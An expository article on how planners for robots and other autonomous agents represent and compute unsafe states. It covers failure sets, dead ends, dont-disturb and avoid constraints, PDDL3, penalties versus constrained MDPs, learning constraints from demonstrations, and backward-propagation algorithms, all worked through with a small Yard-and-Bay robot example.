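# How planners for autonomous agents represent unsafe states

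## Goals, failure states and unsafe states

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions before carrying them out. A planner takes a model of the world, a starting situation and a goal, and computes what an agent, such as a robot or a program, should do to reach the goal. Many agents must also avoid certain outcomes entirely. For example, a delivery robot must never fall down a stairwell on the way to its destination. To handle such prohibitions, some planners classify every state in their model as safe or unsafe, regardless of the current goal.

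### States, actions and policies

A state describes the situation at one moment, in as much detail as the planner needs. For a warehouse robot, it might record the dock where the robot stands and the container it carries. An action takes the agent from one state to another. The planner's model lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and each action's possible outcomes.

In classical planning, the simplest setting, every action has exactly one outcome. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) defines a classical planning problem as a model, an initial state and a set of goal states. Any sequence of actions that ends in a goal state solves the problem, regardless of the states it passes through. The textbook's basic procedure for running a plan checks only whether the agent can apply the next action in the state it observes. The textbook notes that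 most classical formulations omit constraints on states because well-written actions never produce an impossible state, such as one in which a container is both on a robot and at a distant dock. Well-written actions can still lead to a disaster, however, because a disastrous state can be a possible one.

Real actions can also have more than one outcome. *Acting with Nondeterministic Models* (Nau, 2025), a set of lecture slides for the same textbook, uses the example of a harbour where the action "park" may put an unloaded item in either of two parking areas, or in a transit area if neither has space. Such an action is nondeterministic, meaning that the model lists its possible outcomes without giving their probabilities. The probabilities may be unknown, or they may be irrelevant because the designer wants a guarantee that holds for every outcome.

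When an action can have more than one outcome, a fixed sequence of actions is not enough, because the agent has to respond to what actually happened. It needs a policy, which specifies the action to take in each state. In one of Nau's example policies, the agent unloads the item, parks it, and delivers it from the first parking area. If the item ends up anywhere else, the agent has no instruction and stops. The agent can choose its actions but not their outcomes, so a policy can guarantee a result only if it covers every possible outcome.

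### An example: the Yard and the Bay

A robot in a Yard has to reach a Depot. It can take a short way through a Bay or a long way through a Tunnel. The model has six states:

| State | Action | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Yard | go short | Bay |
| Yard | go long | Tunnel |
| Bay | cross | Depot (probability 0.9) or Edge (probability 0.1) |
| Bay | go back | Yard |
| Edge | slide | Fall |
| Tunnel | drive on | Depot, or the Tunnel again after a delay |
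| Depot | stay | Depot |
| Fall | stay | Fall |

The Depot is the goal and the Fall is the harm to avoid. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) adds loops like the two "stay" actions to goals and other final states so that every run can continue for ever. "The robot never fails" then means the same for a robot that has arrived as for one that is still moving.

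### The failure set and the unsafe region

The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened. Here its only member is the Fall. The Edge is not in the set because a robot there is still undamaged.

The unsafe region is larger. A state is unsafe if, for every policy, some possible run from that state enters the failure set. Writing F for the failure set and U for the unsafe region, the definition that Schmalz and Jain use comes to this:

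U = { s : for every policy π, some run of π starting in s contains a state of F }

The safe set contains every state from which at least one policy ensures that no run ever enters F, the set of failure states, whatever outcomes occur. All other states are unsafe. These include every failure state, because a run includes its starting state.

Schmalz and Jain express the same thing as a number. A policy has value 1 in a state if it may lead from there to failure, and 0 if it cannot. The state's value is the lowest value that any policy achieves there, so a state with value 0 is safe and one with value 1 is unsafe.

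In the example, the Fall is unsafe because it is the failure set. The Edge is unsafe because its only action leads to the Fall, so every policy has value 1 there. The Depot is safe because the robot can stay there. The Tunnel is also safe, because driving on either takes the robot to the Depot or leaves it in the Tunnel, and it falls in neither. The robot is safe even if it never leaves the Tunnel, but reaching the Depot depends on fairness, the assumption that an action repeated forever in the same state will produce each of its outcomes again and again. The Yard is safe because the robot can go long.

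The Bay is safe because the robot can go back to the Yard and take the Tunnel, and no run of that policy reaches the Fall. One such policy is enough to make a state safe, even if other policies are not. Every policy that crosses has value 1 in the Bay, since crossing may put the robot on the Edge. The unsafe region therefore consists of the Edge and the Fall.

*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) treats the goal only as a place where a run may stop when searching for safe policies. So a policy that moved back and forth between Yard and Bay forever would prove the Bay safe just as well, though it would deliver nothing.

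The Bay is dangerous because of one of its actions, crossing. Jain and colleagues say that a policy commits a fault when, in a safe state, it chooses an action that may lead to an unsafe one. Crossing is the only possible fault in the example. They illustrate the idea with a driving policy, which may crash because an object hits the car and no other policy could have ruled that out, or because it accelerates towards a wall, which was avoidable. Suppose the car turned a corner 27 steps before hitting the wall. The policy was already heading for the wall at the corner, but turning there may have been harmless. The fault is the later decision, after which no policy could guarantee avoiding the crash.

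If crossing led to the Edge once in a million attempts rather than with probability 0.1, the unsafe region would be the same and crossing would still be a fault. This standard is severe, and designers who want a looser one can instead set a risk threshold, which is the highest acceptable probability of ever reaching the failure set.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives a common description of unsafe states as those from which failure is inevitable. Its formal definition assumes the worst case. The robot chooses its controls while a disturbance such as wind pushes against it, and a state is safe only if some way of steering avoids failure under every disturbance that the model allows. A robot in an unsafe state may therefore still avoid failure if the actual disturbance is less harmful than the worst case.

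Papers use "safe" and "unsafe" differently. Jain and colleagues also use "unsafe" for states that meet the failure condition. Nau calls a policy safe if, from every state it may lead to, at least one run still ends at the goal. Harm is not part of this definition. The robot shuttling between Yard and Bay is unsafe in Nau's sense even though it is safe in the sense defined above.

### Dead ends

A dead end is a state from which the agent cannot reach the goal. For Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are models that attach probabilities to outcomes, *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines a dead end as a state from which the highest probability of reaching the goal, under any policy, is zero. The Edge and the Fall are both dead ends and unsafe states, but a state can have either property without the other.

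A dead end can be harmless, as in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024) illustrates dead ends with a box in a corner. The player can no longer move the box, so the puzzle is unsolvable, but nothing has been damaged and the player can start again.

An unsafe state can still have a route to the goal. Kolobov and colleagues describe a state whose only action leads to a dead end with probability 1 − ε and to the goal with a small probability ε. If the dead end is a fatal accident on Mount Everest, another of their examples, the state is unsafe because the only available policy may end in death, but it is not itself a dead end because the climbers may still reach the summit. The chance of success does not have to be small. If a robot in the Bay could not return to the Yard, it could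 only cross. The Bay would then be unsafe even though the robot would reach the Depot nine times out of ten.

Planning research often treats failure states and unsafe states as the same thing. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) introduces dead ends specifically to handle failure events. Kolobov and colleagues class both a missed concert and a death on Everest as dead ends and distinguish them by penalty, which is at most the ticket price for the concert and infinite for the death. This works as long as every harm also ends the mission, but it fails for a robot that knocks someone over and still arrives on time, because that robot never enters a dead end.

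Dead ends also depend on the goal. If the robot's next job is to return to the Yard, the Depot becomes a dead end, because in this model the robot can never leave it. The Tunnel becomes one too, because it leads only to the Depot. The unsafe region is still the Edge and the Fall.

### What a global representation adds

A representation of unsafe states is global if it classifies every state of the model as safe or unsafe, whatever the current goal or route. Checking only the states along one plan against the failure set takes less computation.

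Suppose the robot plans to go short and then cross. The plan passes the check because it is meant to go through the Yard, the Bay and the Depot, and none of these is the Fall. A more careful robot might check all the states its next action could produce before each step. In the Bay, it would find that crossing leads to the Depot or the Edge, and it would cross because neither is the Fall. If it landed on the Edge, the same check would detect the Fall one step ahead, but sliding would be the only action left.

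A global classification labels the Edge as unsafe before the robot sets out. The same one-step look from the Bay now detects the danger while the robot can still turn back. A shield, a component that blocks or replaces dangerous actions, can use this kind of lookup. Looking two steps ahead would also have saved the robot here, but no fixed number of steps is enough in general, because a fast-moving vehicle's collision may become unavoidable long before it happens.

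A planner that could compare whole policies to the end of every run would not need a map of the unsafe region. Qadri and colleagues prove that forbidding only the failure set leads to the same best policies as forbidding the entire unsafe region. A policy guaranteed never to fail cannot pass through a state from which no such guarantee exists, and a policy that stays out of the unsafe region also stays out of the failure set inside it. The map is useful for agents that look only a few steps ahead or follow a policy learned by trial and error. It also saves work when goals change often, because the planner can reuse it for each new delivery.

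A global representation, or "map", can be a formula, a function, or a procedure that classifies any given state on request, rather than a list of states. Schmalz and Jain, for example, test their methods on problems with up to 80 whole-number variables bounded by 70, which have far too many combinations for any computer to list.

### What people state and what the planner derives

People specify the failure set, because computation cannot decide what counts as harm. The failure set and the model together determine the unsafe region. In a finite model, an algorithm can compute this region by working backwards from the failure states.

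Qadri and colleagues illustrate the difference between failure states and unsafe states with a car that has to drive through a forest without hitting a tree. The tree's location determines the failure set. The unsafe region also includes the positions and speeds from which the driver can no longer be sure of missing the tree. In their simulations, two cars faced the same circular obstacle and the same range of disturbances. The agile car could adjust its speed and its turning rate by up to 1.5 units in either direction, the sluggish one by up to 0.7. Both cars had the same failure set, but the sluggish car had a larger unsafe region. For a sufficiently agile car, the unsafe region nearly coincides with the obstacle, so the two sets are easy to confuse.

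The robot's unsafe region depends on its model in the same way. If engineers fit a ramp that always lets the robot climb from the Edge back to the Bay, the Edge becomes safe and only the Fall remains unsafe, even though the definition of harm hasn't changed. Errors in the model also affect what the planner treats as safe. If the engineers had never noticed that crossing can end on the Edge and had left that outcome out of the model, the planner would still classify the Edge and the Fall as unsafe, but it would treat crossing the Bay as free of danger.

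## Stating what must never happen

Even a small model can contain millions of failure states, so designers usually write a condition that identifies them, such as "the robot is in the Fall" or "a file is gone and no backup exists", rather than list them. The exact form of the condition matters because some conditions forbid a harm outright, while others only forbid the agent to add to it.

### Forbidding new damage

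Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, developed an early way to give planners such conditions. In one of their examples, a program told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape. They assume a classical planning model, in which the agent knows the initial state completely and only the agent changes the world.

Their main tool is a constraint called dont-disturb. A user who wants to protect files that have no backup would write:

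dont-disturb( written-to-tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file) )

The letter f stands for any file and ∨ means "or", so the condition is that each file is on tape or still exists. The condition becomes false if the agent deletes a file that has no backup on tape.

For the formal definition, let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the j-th action. Let Cθ be the condition C with particular objects filled in, such as one named file. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j and every θ:

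if Cθ is true in W₀, then Cθ is true in Wⱼ

If an instance of a protected condition was already false at the start, the agent has no duty regarding it. In Weld and Etzioni's example, the files of a user called Gore should be protected from readers. If his ".plan" file is already readable, the agent may leave it that way, but it must not make any of his other files readable. Similarly, an agent may delete temporary files it created, because they neither existed nor were on tape at the start.

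Before the planner adds an action to a plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and works out when the effect would break it. The command that deletes paper.tex breaks the constraint above exactly when paper.tex is not on tape. The planner then has four possible repairs:

| Repair | When the planner can use it | Deleting paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new damage | Impossible, because the file exists at the start |
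| Confront | The effect occurs only under some condition, and the planner can make that condition false beforehand | Impossible, because the command always deletes the file |
| Evade | The planner can make another part of the constraint true, so that the effect no longer breaks it | Possible, if the agent first copies the file to tape |
| Refuse | Always | The planner drops the action and looks for another way to free space |

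If no safe plan exists, the agent should decline the order, because dont-disturb constraints take priority over the user's goals. The test takes little computation, but its effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer plans to examine, yet it may force the planner to search much deeper for a safe one, or even to search forever.

Some conditions only need to hold at the end. For example, an agent may have to decompress a file to read it, and the user just wants it compressed again afterwards. Weld and Etzioni call this weaker constraint restore. If Cθ was true at the start, it must be true again after the last action, unless the goal itself requires it to be false. Their planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds clean-up steps, abandoning any that it cannot achieve. It does not reconsider the first plan at that stage, so if that plan includes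 an action with irreversible side effects, they remain even if a cleaner action would have reached the same goal.

Dont-disturb therefore takes priority over the goal, and the goal takes priority over restore. An agent should carry out an instruction even if the only way to do so leaves a file decompressed, but not if the only way destroys a file that has no backup.

### Why these constraints never conflict

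Ordinary constraints can contradict each other. If one user demands that a file always be readable and another demands that it never be readable, no plan satisfies both, and Weld and Etzioni point out that no algorithm can detect every such conflict between general logical conditions. Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. Rewritten as dont-disturb constraints, the two users' demands become "do not make the file unreadable if it is readable now" and "do not make it readable if it is unreadable now". An agent can satisfy both by leaving the file's readability unchanged.

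The drawback is that the agent tolerates harm that was there before it started. Each new command sets a new starting point, so if a disk fault exposes Gore's files between two commands, the agent may leave them exposed during the second. The failure set also depends on the initial state, because it contains every state in which some instance of C that was true at the start has become false. A map of unsafe states that the planner computed for the first command may therefore be wrong for the second.

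Consistency also depends on the world not changing while the agent does nothing. The robot on the Edge cannot do nothing, because its only action is to slide. Even if the world doesn't change on its own, consistent constraints may rule out every plan that reaches the goal.

Weld and Etzioni left open whether dont-disturb is the right way to represent harm. Someone still has to think of each dont-disturb condition in advance. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that breaks a vase because the vase is on the shortest path and the robot's instructions mention only the destination.

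### Avoid conditions and PDDL3

An avoid condition forbids a harm outright. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a logical formula φ that must be false in the initial state and after every action of the plan. The failure set is the set of states in which φ is true, so it does not depend on the starting point or the goal. For the robot in the Yard, φ is "the robot is in the Fall". For Gore's files, φ would be "one of Gore's files is readable". His ".plan" file is readable from the start, so no plan would comply.

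A planner can enforce an avoid condition φ by adding "φ is false" to the preconditions of every action and to the goal. If an action makes φ true, no action can follow it and the goal is not satisfied, so the planner rejects the plan. Steinmetz and colleagues found that this translation often works poorly, and developed search methods that recognise earlier when every route to the goal passes through φ.

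Avoid conditions are a special case of the constraints in PDDL3, a version of the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard language for describing planning problems. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, explain how it judges a plan by the whole sequence of states that the plan produces. Among its operators are:

- "always": a condition is true in every state. A fragile block never has anything on top of it.
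- "sometime": a condition is true in at least one state. At some point, all the blocks are on the table.
- "at-most-once": a condition is true during at most one unbroken stretch. A truck that leaves a town may not come back to it.
- "sometime-before": if one condition becomes true, another was true earlier. A robot that enters the Tunnel has already passed an inspection.

An avoid condition has the form "always not φ", which logicians write as G¬φ. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* (Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, 2023) applies the same operators to the actions in a plan instead of the states.

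A PDDL description consists of a domain file, which describes the actions, and a problem file, which gives the initial state and the goal. PDDL3 lets designers put constraints in either file. Gerevini and Long suggest the domain file for safety conditions, legal requirements and operating procedures, which every valid plan must respect even though they are not physical limits. Constraints in the domain file still apply when the goal changes.

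Some of these rules depend on history. Whether the truck may enter a town depends on whether it has been there before, which can't be determined from its current position. The designer can turn such a rule into an avoid condition by recording past visits in the state. Software can also do this automatically by attaching a small automaton, a machine that moves between a few internal states as the plan unfolds. For "always not φ" it needs only two, one for "φ has never been true" and one for "φ has been true".

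### Forbidding states instead of actions

Designers could also list which actions the agent must not take in which states. In the Yard and Bay example the list would be short, because crossing in the Bay is the only fault. But to write it, designers would have to work out where crossing can lead, which is the planner's job. They would also have to revise the list whenever engineers added a new action, while the rule "never be in the Fall" would stay the same.

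*Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (Vermaelen and Holvoet, 2023) describes a factory robot that carries workpieces on a small conveyor belt. The belt must be off whenever the robot is in the corridor or at the charger, or the robot could drop its load near people. The planner, Tumato, originally accepted only rules about actions, so the designer had to forbid receiving or delivering a workpiece in the corridor, since either could start the belt. The designer also had to forbid every movement that could end in the corridor or at the charger while the belt was running. The extended planner instead needs only one rule, which states that the belt is off if the robot is in the corridor or at the charger.

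The planner works out the consequences of such a rule itself. When the robot is at a workstation with the belt running, the planner makes it stop the belt before driving away, because a robot that did both at once might reach the corridor before the belt had stopped. Vermaelen and Holvoet estimate that designers need to write about a tenth as many rules this way. They base this on a small example with 32 states and 8 actions, and had not yet studied how well designers work with the new rules.

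### Constraints and penalties

A designer can also penalize a harm instead of forbidding it. PDDL3 allows this through preferences, each with a weight that the planner adds to a plan's penalty if the plan violates that preference. In one of Gerevini and Long's examples, the first plan violates preferences with weights 10 and 1, for a penalty of 11, and the second violates preferences with weights 5 and 1, for a penalty of 6, so the planner chooses the second. The preference with weight 10 is that a truck is always clean. If it were a hard constraint, it would have ruled out the first plan instead of adding 10 to its penalty.

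Penalties make safety depend on how much the goal is worth. Let v be the robot's average gain from crossing the Bay instead of taking the Tunnel, before any penalty, and let L be the penalty for a fall. Crossing ends in a fall one time in ten, so the average penalty is 0.1 L. A robot that maximises its average reward will stay off the crossing only if

0.1 L > v

The penalty L must be above 50 for a routine delivery with v = 5, and above 5,000 for an urgent one with v = 500. With a penalty of 1,000, the robot would stay safe on the routine delivery but cross on the urgent one. The designer therefore has to adjust L for each goal, whereas the constraint "never be in the Fall" rules out crossing in both cases.

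*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes a similar case about training neural networks. It shows that sometimes no fixed penalty gives the right answer. Suppose the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The best permitted choice is x = π/6. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos x + c sin x for some fixed c. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which is needlessly cautious. No value of c produces π/6. For convex problems, a correct penalty exists, but the designer rarely knows it beforehand.

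Finding a workable penalty can also take a lot of computation. In one experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, a network had to use no more than half of its parameters. Finding a penalty that came within one percentage point of that target took seven complete training runs, while a method that handled the constraint directly took one. They also worry about accountability. Anyone can see when an engineer relaxes a stated limit, but lowering a penalty has the same effect and looks like routine tuning. They accept penalties for genuine preferences.

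Weld and Etzioni had a computational reason to prefer constraints. A planner that weighs harms against benefits has to find the best plan, which may mean examining every plan, while one that works with constraints can stop at the first plan that meets them.

### When a constraint forbids everything useful

Absolute constraints also have a serious drawback, because they can rule out most useful actions. Suppose that one trip in a million through the Tunnel also ends in the Fall. The Tunnel is then unsafe, so going long is a fault just as crossing is, and a robot that must never risk a fall can only move between the Yard and the Bay. Most real machines are in this position, since almost any useful movement carries some risk.

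Without added assumptions, Vermaelen and Holvoet's planner finds no policy for a robot on a five-by-five grid whose outer cells are forbidden. Each move may carry the robot diagonally instead of straight ahead, so in many cells every move could end in a forbidden cell, and the robot has no permitted action. The planner requires an instruction for every valid state, so the designer has to add assumptions that exclude those cells.

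A penalty works better than an absolute constraint when the Tunnel is dangerous. With L = 1,000, the robot's average penalty is 0.001 for taking the Tunnel and 100 for crossing, so it takes the Tunnel for a routine delivery. However, if a designer sets L at a billion to be sure of deterring every crossing, the average penalty for the Tunnel rises to 1,000. The robot may then stay where it is, just as it would under the absolute constraint.

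A constrained Markov decision process offers a way between the two. It is a Markov decision process that has a cost function c in addition to the reward function r. Writing J(π, r) for the expected total reward of a policy π and J(π, c) for its expected total cost, the planner has to solve:

maximise J(π, r) over all policies π, subject to J(π, c) ≤ δ

The number δ caps the expected cost. If the cost is 1 when the robot first enters the failure set and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of failure and δ is a risk threshold. With δ = 0.001, the robot may use the dangerous Tunnel on some trips but not all, whether the delivery is worth 5 or 500. With δ = 0, the cap is again an absolute prohibition.

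Because the cap applies to an average, it can have odd results. If the Tunnel is safe again and δ = 0.05, the best policy is to cross on a random half of trips. The robot then falls on 5% of its trips, the most the cap allows. A fixed penalty cannot produce this behaviour reliably. With v = 5, the robot always crosses if L is below 50 and never crosses if it is above 50. At exactly 50, the two routes are equally good.

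Many solvers adjust the penalty internally, raising it while the expected cost is above the cap and lowering it while the cost is below. With the designer's cap fixed at 5%, the correct penalty is 50 when v = 5 and 5,000 when v = 500. The solver has to find this penalty and then choose the right mixture of routes.

Some papers use the same name for a stricter problem. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) requires the constraint to hold at every step with probability 1, not just on average.

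### Learning constraints from demonstrations

Some prohibitions are hard to write down. Qadri and colleagues mention an off-road vehicle that should avoid any terrain that would flip it over. An experienced driver may recognise such terrain without being able to define it, so researchers try to infer the constraint from the driver's behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines this task, also known as inverse constraint learning, as using records of what experts do to infer the implicit constraints they follow.

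The inference starts from rewards that the expert passed up. If an expert driver always takes the Tunnel although the short route gives more reward, something on that route is probably forbidden. An observer who sees only the driver's route cannot tell whether the forbidden part is the Bay, the Edge or the Fall.

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) measured how far demonstrations narrow down the possible sets of forbidden states. They assume that the learner is given a model of how the system moves and how the expert ranks paths. If a demonstration is the best permitted path, every path that ranks higher must pass through at least one forbidden state. In a test on a grid of 25 cells, more than 33 million sets of forbidden cells were possible before any demonstrations. Four demonstrations reduced these to 256 when the learner used only the fact that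 the demonstrated paths were safe. When it also used the higher-ranked paths that the expert had rejected, three sets remained, and no further task could have distinguished between them.

Chou and colleagues also proved a limit on this kind of learning. If the system can move at most a distance Δx in one step, the learner can be certain only about forbidden states within Δx of the edge of the forbidden region. A path that goes deeper must first pass through this outer layer, and the expert may have rejected it for that reason alone.

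They see another problem with treating the expert's constraint as a penalty. The learner could no longer tell whether the expert took a detour to avoid the penalty or because the detour was better for that particular task, which would make it hard to apply what it learned to other tasks.

### Why demonstrations reveal the unsafe region

Qadri and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, such methods recover the unsafe region rather than the failure set when the learner compares the states it visits with those the expert visits.

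The proof considers an expert who maximises reward while never entering the failure set, but who otherwise varies its behaviour as much as possible. Technically, the expert's objective includes entropy, a measure of randomness. The learner starts with no constraint and maximises the same objective. Because nothing is forbidden, it visits every state at least occasionally. A classifier then learns to tell the learner's states from the expert's. Writing ρ_L(s) and ρ_E(s) for how often the learner and the expert visit state s, the best possible classifier gives each state the score

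ĉ(s) = log( ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s) )

An expert that never fails also stays out of the unsafe region, so ρ_E(s) is zero there and the score is infinite. The expert's randomness takes it into every safe state at least occasionally, so the score is finite everywhere else.

In the Yard and Bay example, the expert visits the Yard, the Tunnel and the Depot. It sometimes enters the Bay and goes back, but it never crosses, so it never reaches the Edge or the Fall. The learner reaches all six states, so the learned constraint forbids both the Edge and the Fall, although the failure set contains only the Fall. A robot that could climb back from the Edge would not need to avoid it, but the learned constraint would still forbid it.

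The example also shows how much the proof depends on the expert's randomness. A real driver has no reason to enter the Bay only to turn round, and if the expert never goes there, the learner marks the Bay as forbidden too. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard in practice to guarantee that demonstrations cover every safe state. Demonstrating several tasks helps, because each task takes the expert through different states.

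They tested the result in simulation with the agile and sluggish cars described earlier. Each car had to drive between various start and goal positions around a circular obstacle of radius 1, while a disturbance pushed it by up to 0.6 units along each axis. The expert demonstrations came from driving policies that the researchers had trained with full knowledge of the obstacle. A neural network used about 200 demonstrations per car to learn which combinations of position and heading to avoid.

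The researchers also calculated the true unsafe region of each car on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 points. The learned regions resembled the calculated ones, and the sluggish car had the larger one, as the theory predicts. Some states were mislabeled, which the researchers attribute to gaps in the demonstrations. These results are good support for the theorem in a simple system with three variables and one obstacle, but they do not show how well the method works with human drivers or more complicated machines.

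The result is consistent with the work of Chou and colleagues, whose method has a stricter standard of proof. The method infers only that each rejected path contains some forbidden state, and it marks a grid cell as certainly forbidden only if no other explanation fits all the paths. When a path passes through a doomed but undamaged state and then hits a tree, the collision alone can explain why the expert rejected it. Under certain conditions on the grid and step size, the cells marked as certain lie inside the true forbidden set. Because the standard is strict, the method may identify only a small part of that set.

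To recover the failure set itself, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several systems that move differently and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. With several cars, a tree would stay in the set because it is an obstacle for all of them, but a position from which only a sluggish car could not avoid crashing would be removed. The remaining set would still be too large if all the systems shared a weakness, such as poor brakes.

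Other researchers have tried to fill the gaps in the demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that chooses the start and goal positions for each new demonstration, so that the expert's route reveals as much as possible about the constraint. Zhang and colleagues use the safe demonstrations to learn how the system moves near the demonstrated paths. They then simulate nearby paths that would have earned more reward and treat them as probable violations, so no real machine has to break the constraint. They report that, in simulated control tasks, this method produced more accurate constraints and safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from fixed data sets.

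*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents an algorithm that combines an action's expected reward and an estimate of its safety into one value. The algorithm may accept potentially unsafe steps if their expected reward is high enough. As with a penalty for unsafe states, the agent's safety then depends partly on how much reward the task offers.

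## Computing the unsafe region in a finite model

When designers can state the failure set and the model is finite, a planner can compute the unsafe region exactly, without demonstrations. The standard method, backward propagation, starts from the failure states and repeatedly adds any state in which every action may lead to a state already in the set. Machines that move continuously have infinitely many states and need other methods, though the idea is similar.

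### Backward propagation

As before, a safe state has value 0 and an unsafe state has value 1. Writing A(s) for the actions available in state s and T(s, a) for the possible outcomes of action a there, Schmalz and Jain update the value of a state that is not itself a failure state as follows:

V(s) ← min over a in A(s) of ( max over s′ in T(s, a) of V(s′) )

The agent chooses its actions but not their outcomes, so an action is as bad as its worst outcome (the maximum), and a state is as good as its best action (the minimum).

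A planner could apply this update to every state repeatedly until no value changes, a method called value iteration. The result can depend on the starting values because the equation can have more than one solution. In the Yard and Bay example, giving every state the value 1 satisfies the equation, although four of the six states are safe. The Depot's only action leads back to the Depot, so any value there satisfies the equation, and if the Depot has the value 1, every other state can have it too. Jain and colleagues show that value iteration reaches the correct solution, which is the smallest one, if it starts from 0, treating every state as safe until an update raises its value.

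Value iteration can also waste many updates. Suppose a corridor of 1,000 states leads to a failure, with no way to turn back. If the planner starts each sweep at the state farthest from the failure and works toward it, it finds only one more unsafe state per sweep, so it needs about 1,000 sweeps and a million updates.

Schmalz and Jain's algorithm Prop-U, short for "propagate unsafe states", avoids the repeated sweeps by marking both states and actions:

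1. Mark every failure state and put it on a work list.
2. Take a state s′ off the list.
3. Mark every action, in any state, that has s′ as a possible outcome.
4. If this leaves an unmarked state with no unmarked action, mark the state and put it on the list.
5. Return to step 2 until the list is empty.

An action is marked once its maximum in the update becomes 1. If every action in a state is marked, the minimum over those actions is also 1, so the state is unsafe.

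In the Yard and Bay example, the work list starts with only the Fall:

| State taken off the list | Actions marked | States marked |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | "stay" in the Fall, "slide" on the Edge | Edge |
| Edge | "cross" in the Bay | None |

The algorithm marks the Edge because sliding is its only action, but leaves the Bay unmarked because the robot can still go back to the Yard. The list is now empty, and the marked states are the Edge and the Fall. Crossing is the only marked action in a safe state, so a planner that blocks such actions stops the robot from crossing when it is in the Bay and allows every other action.

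### Why the result is exact

Every state that Prop-U marks is unsafe. The algorithm starts with the failure states and adds another state only when each of its actions may lead to a state already marked. Whatever actions the agent chooses from an added state, it may therefore pass through successively earlier-marked states until it reaches a failure state.

Every unsafe state also gets a mark. When the algorithm stops, each unmarked state has at least one unmarked action, which leads only to unmarked states. A policy that always chooses such an action keeps the agent in unmarked states. None of these is a failure state, so every unmarked state is safe.

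The method comes from the theory of reachability games, in which one player tries to reach certain states and the other tries to prevent it. Here the agent chooses the actions and an imaginary opponent chooses their outcomes. The fairness assumption, that an action repeated forever produces all its outcomes, makes no difference because the opponent wants to reach a failure state in a finite number of steps and gains nothing by keeping the agent in a loop.

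Prop-U is also fast relative to the size of the model. Each state enters the work list at most once, and when the algorithm removes a state, it checks each transition into that state once. A transition is one possible outcome of one action. If m is the number of actions, counted separately for each state, and b is the largest number of outcomes any action has, the model has at most bm transitions, so the running time grows in proportion to bm. The robot's model has ten transitions, and Prop-U checks three of them. In the corridor, it takes about 1,000 steps instead of a million. Schmalz and Jain think it unlikely that any algorithm has a better worst case.

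### Why backward propagation fails at scale

An algorithm that runs in time proportional to the number of transitions is of little use when that number is extremely large. A model with 30 yes/no variables has more than a billion states, and each additional one doubles the total. Schmalz and Jain's largest test problems have 80 variables, and if each can take 70 values, there are about 10¹⁴⁷ combinations.

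A short failure condition can cover a large share of the states. A condition that requires only that one variable be zero would be true in more than 10¹⁴⁵ states. Prop-U starts by putting every failure state on its work list, and it ran out of memory at that step. Many of those states may also be unreachable from where the agent starts, but an algorithm that works backwards cannot identify which ones.

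The usual remedy is to store sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD is a branching diagram that tests one yes/no variable at a time and ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". When two branches continue identically, the diagram stores the continuation only once, so a small diagram can describe a very large set. A whole number takes several yes/no variables, one for each binary digit.

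With binary decision diagrams (BDDs), a planner can work on all states at once. Let R be the set of unsafe states found so far. For each action, the planner computes a BDD of the states in which the action is available and may lead into R. It combines these BDDs to find the states in which every available action may lead into R, adds those states to R, and repeats until R stops growing.

In Schmalz and Jain's problems, the diagram for the failure condition was small, but after a few rounds of propagation the diagrams grew so large that this version also ran out of memory. One reason may be that the unsafe region depends on more variables than the failure condition does. Suppose a truck must not pass the end of a line and can reduce its speed by one unit before each move. The failure condition depends only on the truck's position, but a truck at speed 4 travels at least another 3 + 2 + 1 =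 6 cells before it stops, so the unsafe region depends on both position and speed. Other variables, such as which packages the truck carries, may complicate the region further.

Schmalz and Jain conclude that backward propagation seems fundamentally unsuited to their problems. Their evidence comes from one set of benchmarks on machines with 12 GB of memory, and binary decision diagrams (BDDs) remain a leading tool for this kind of computation. How well BDDs work depends on whether the unsafe region has a compact description, which designers may not know until they try.

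### Searching forward for one safe policy

A planner that only needs to know whether its current state is safe can search forward from that state for one safe policy. If it finds one quickly, it never has to look at most of the model.

Jain and colleagues developed a search of this kind called TarjanSafe. It tries an action and follows each outcome in turn, going as deep as it can before backing up. If an outcome turns out to be unsafe, the search drops that action and tries the next one. If a state has no actions left, the search marks it as unsafe. When an outcome leads back to a state on the current path, the search provisionally accepts that outcome, because the agent could repeat the loop forever without harm.

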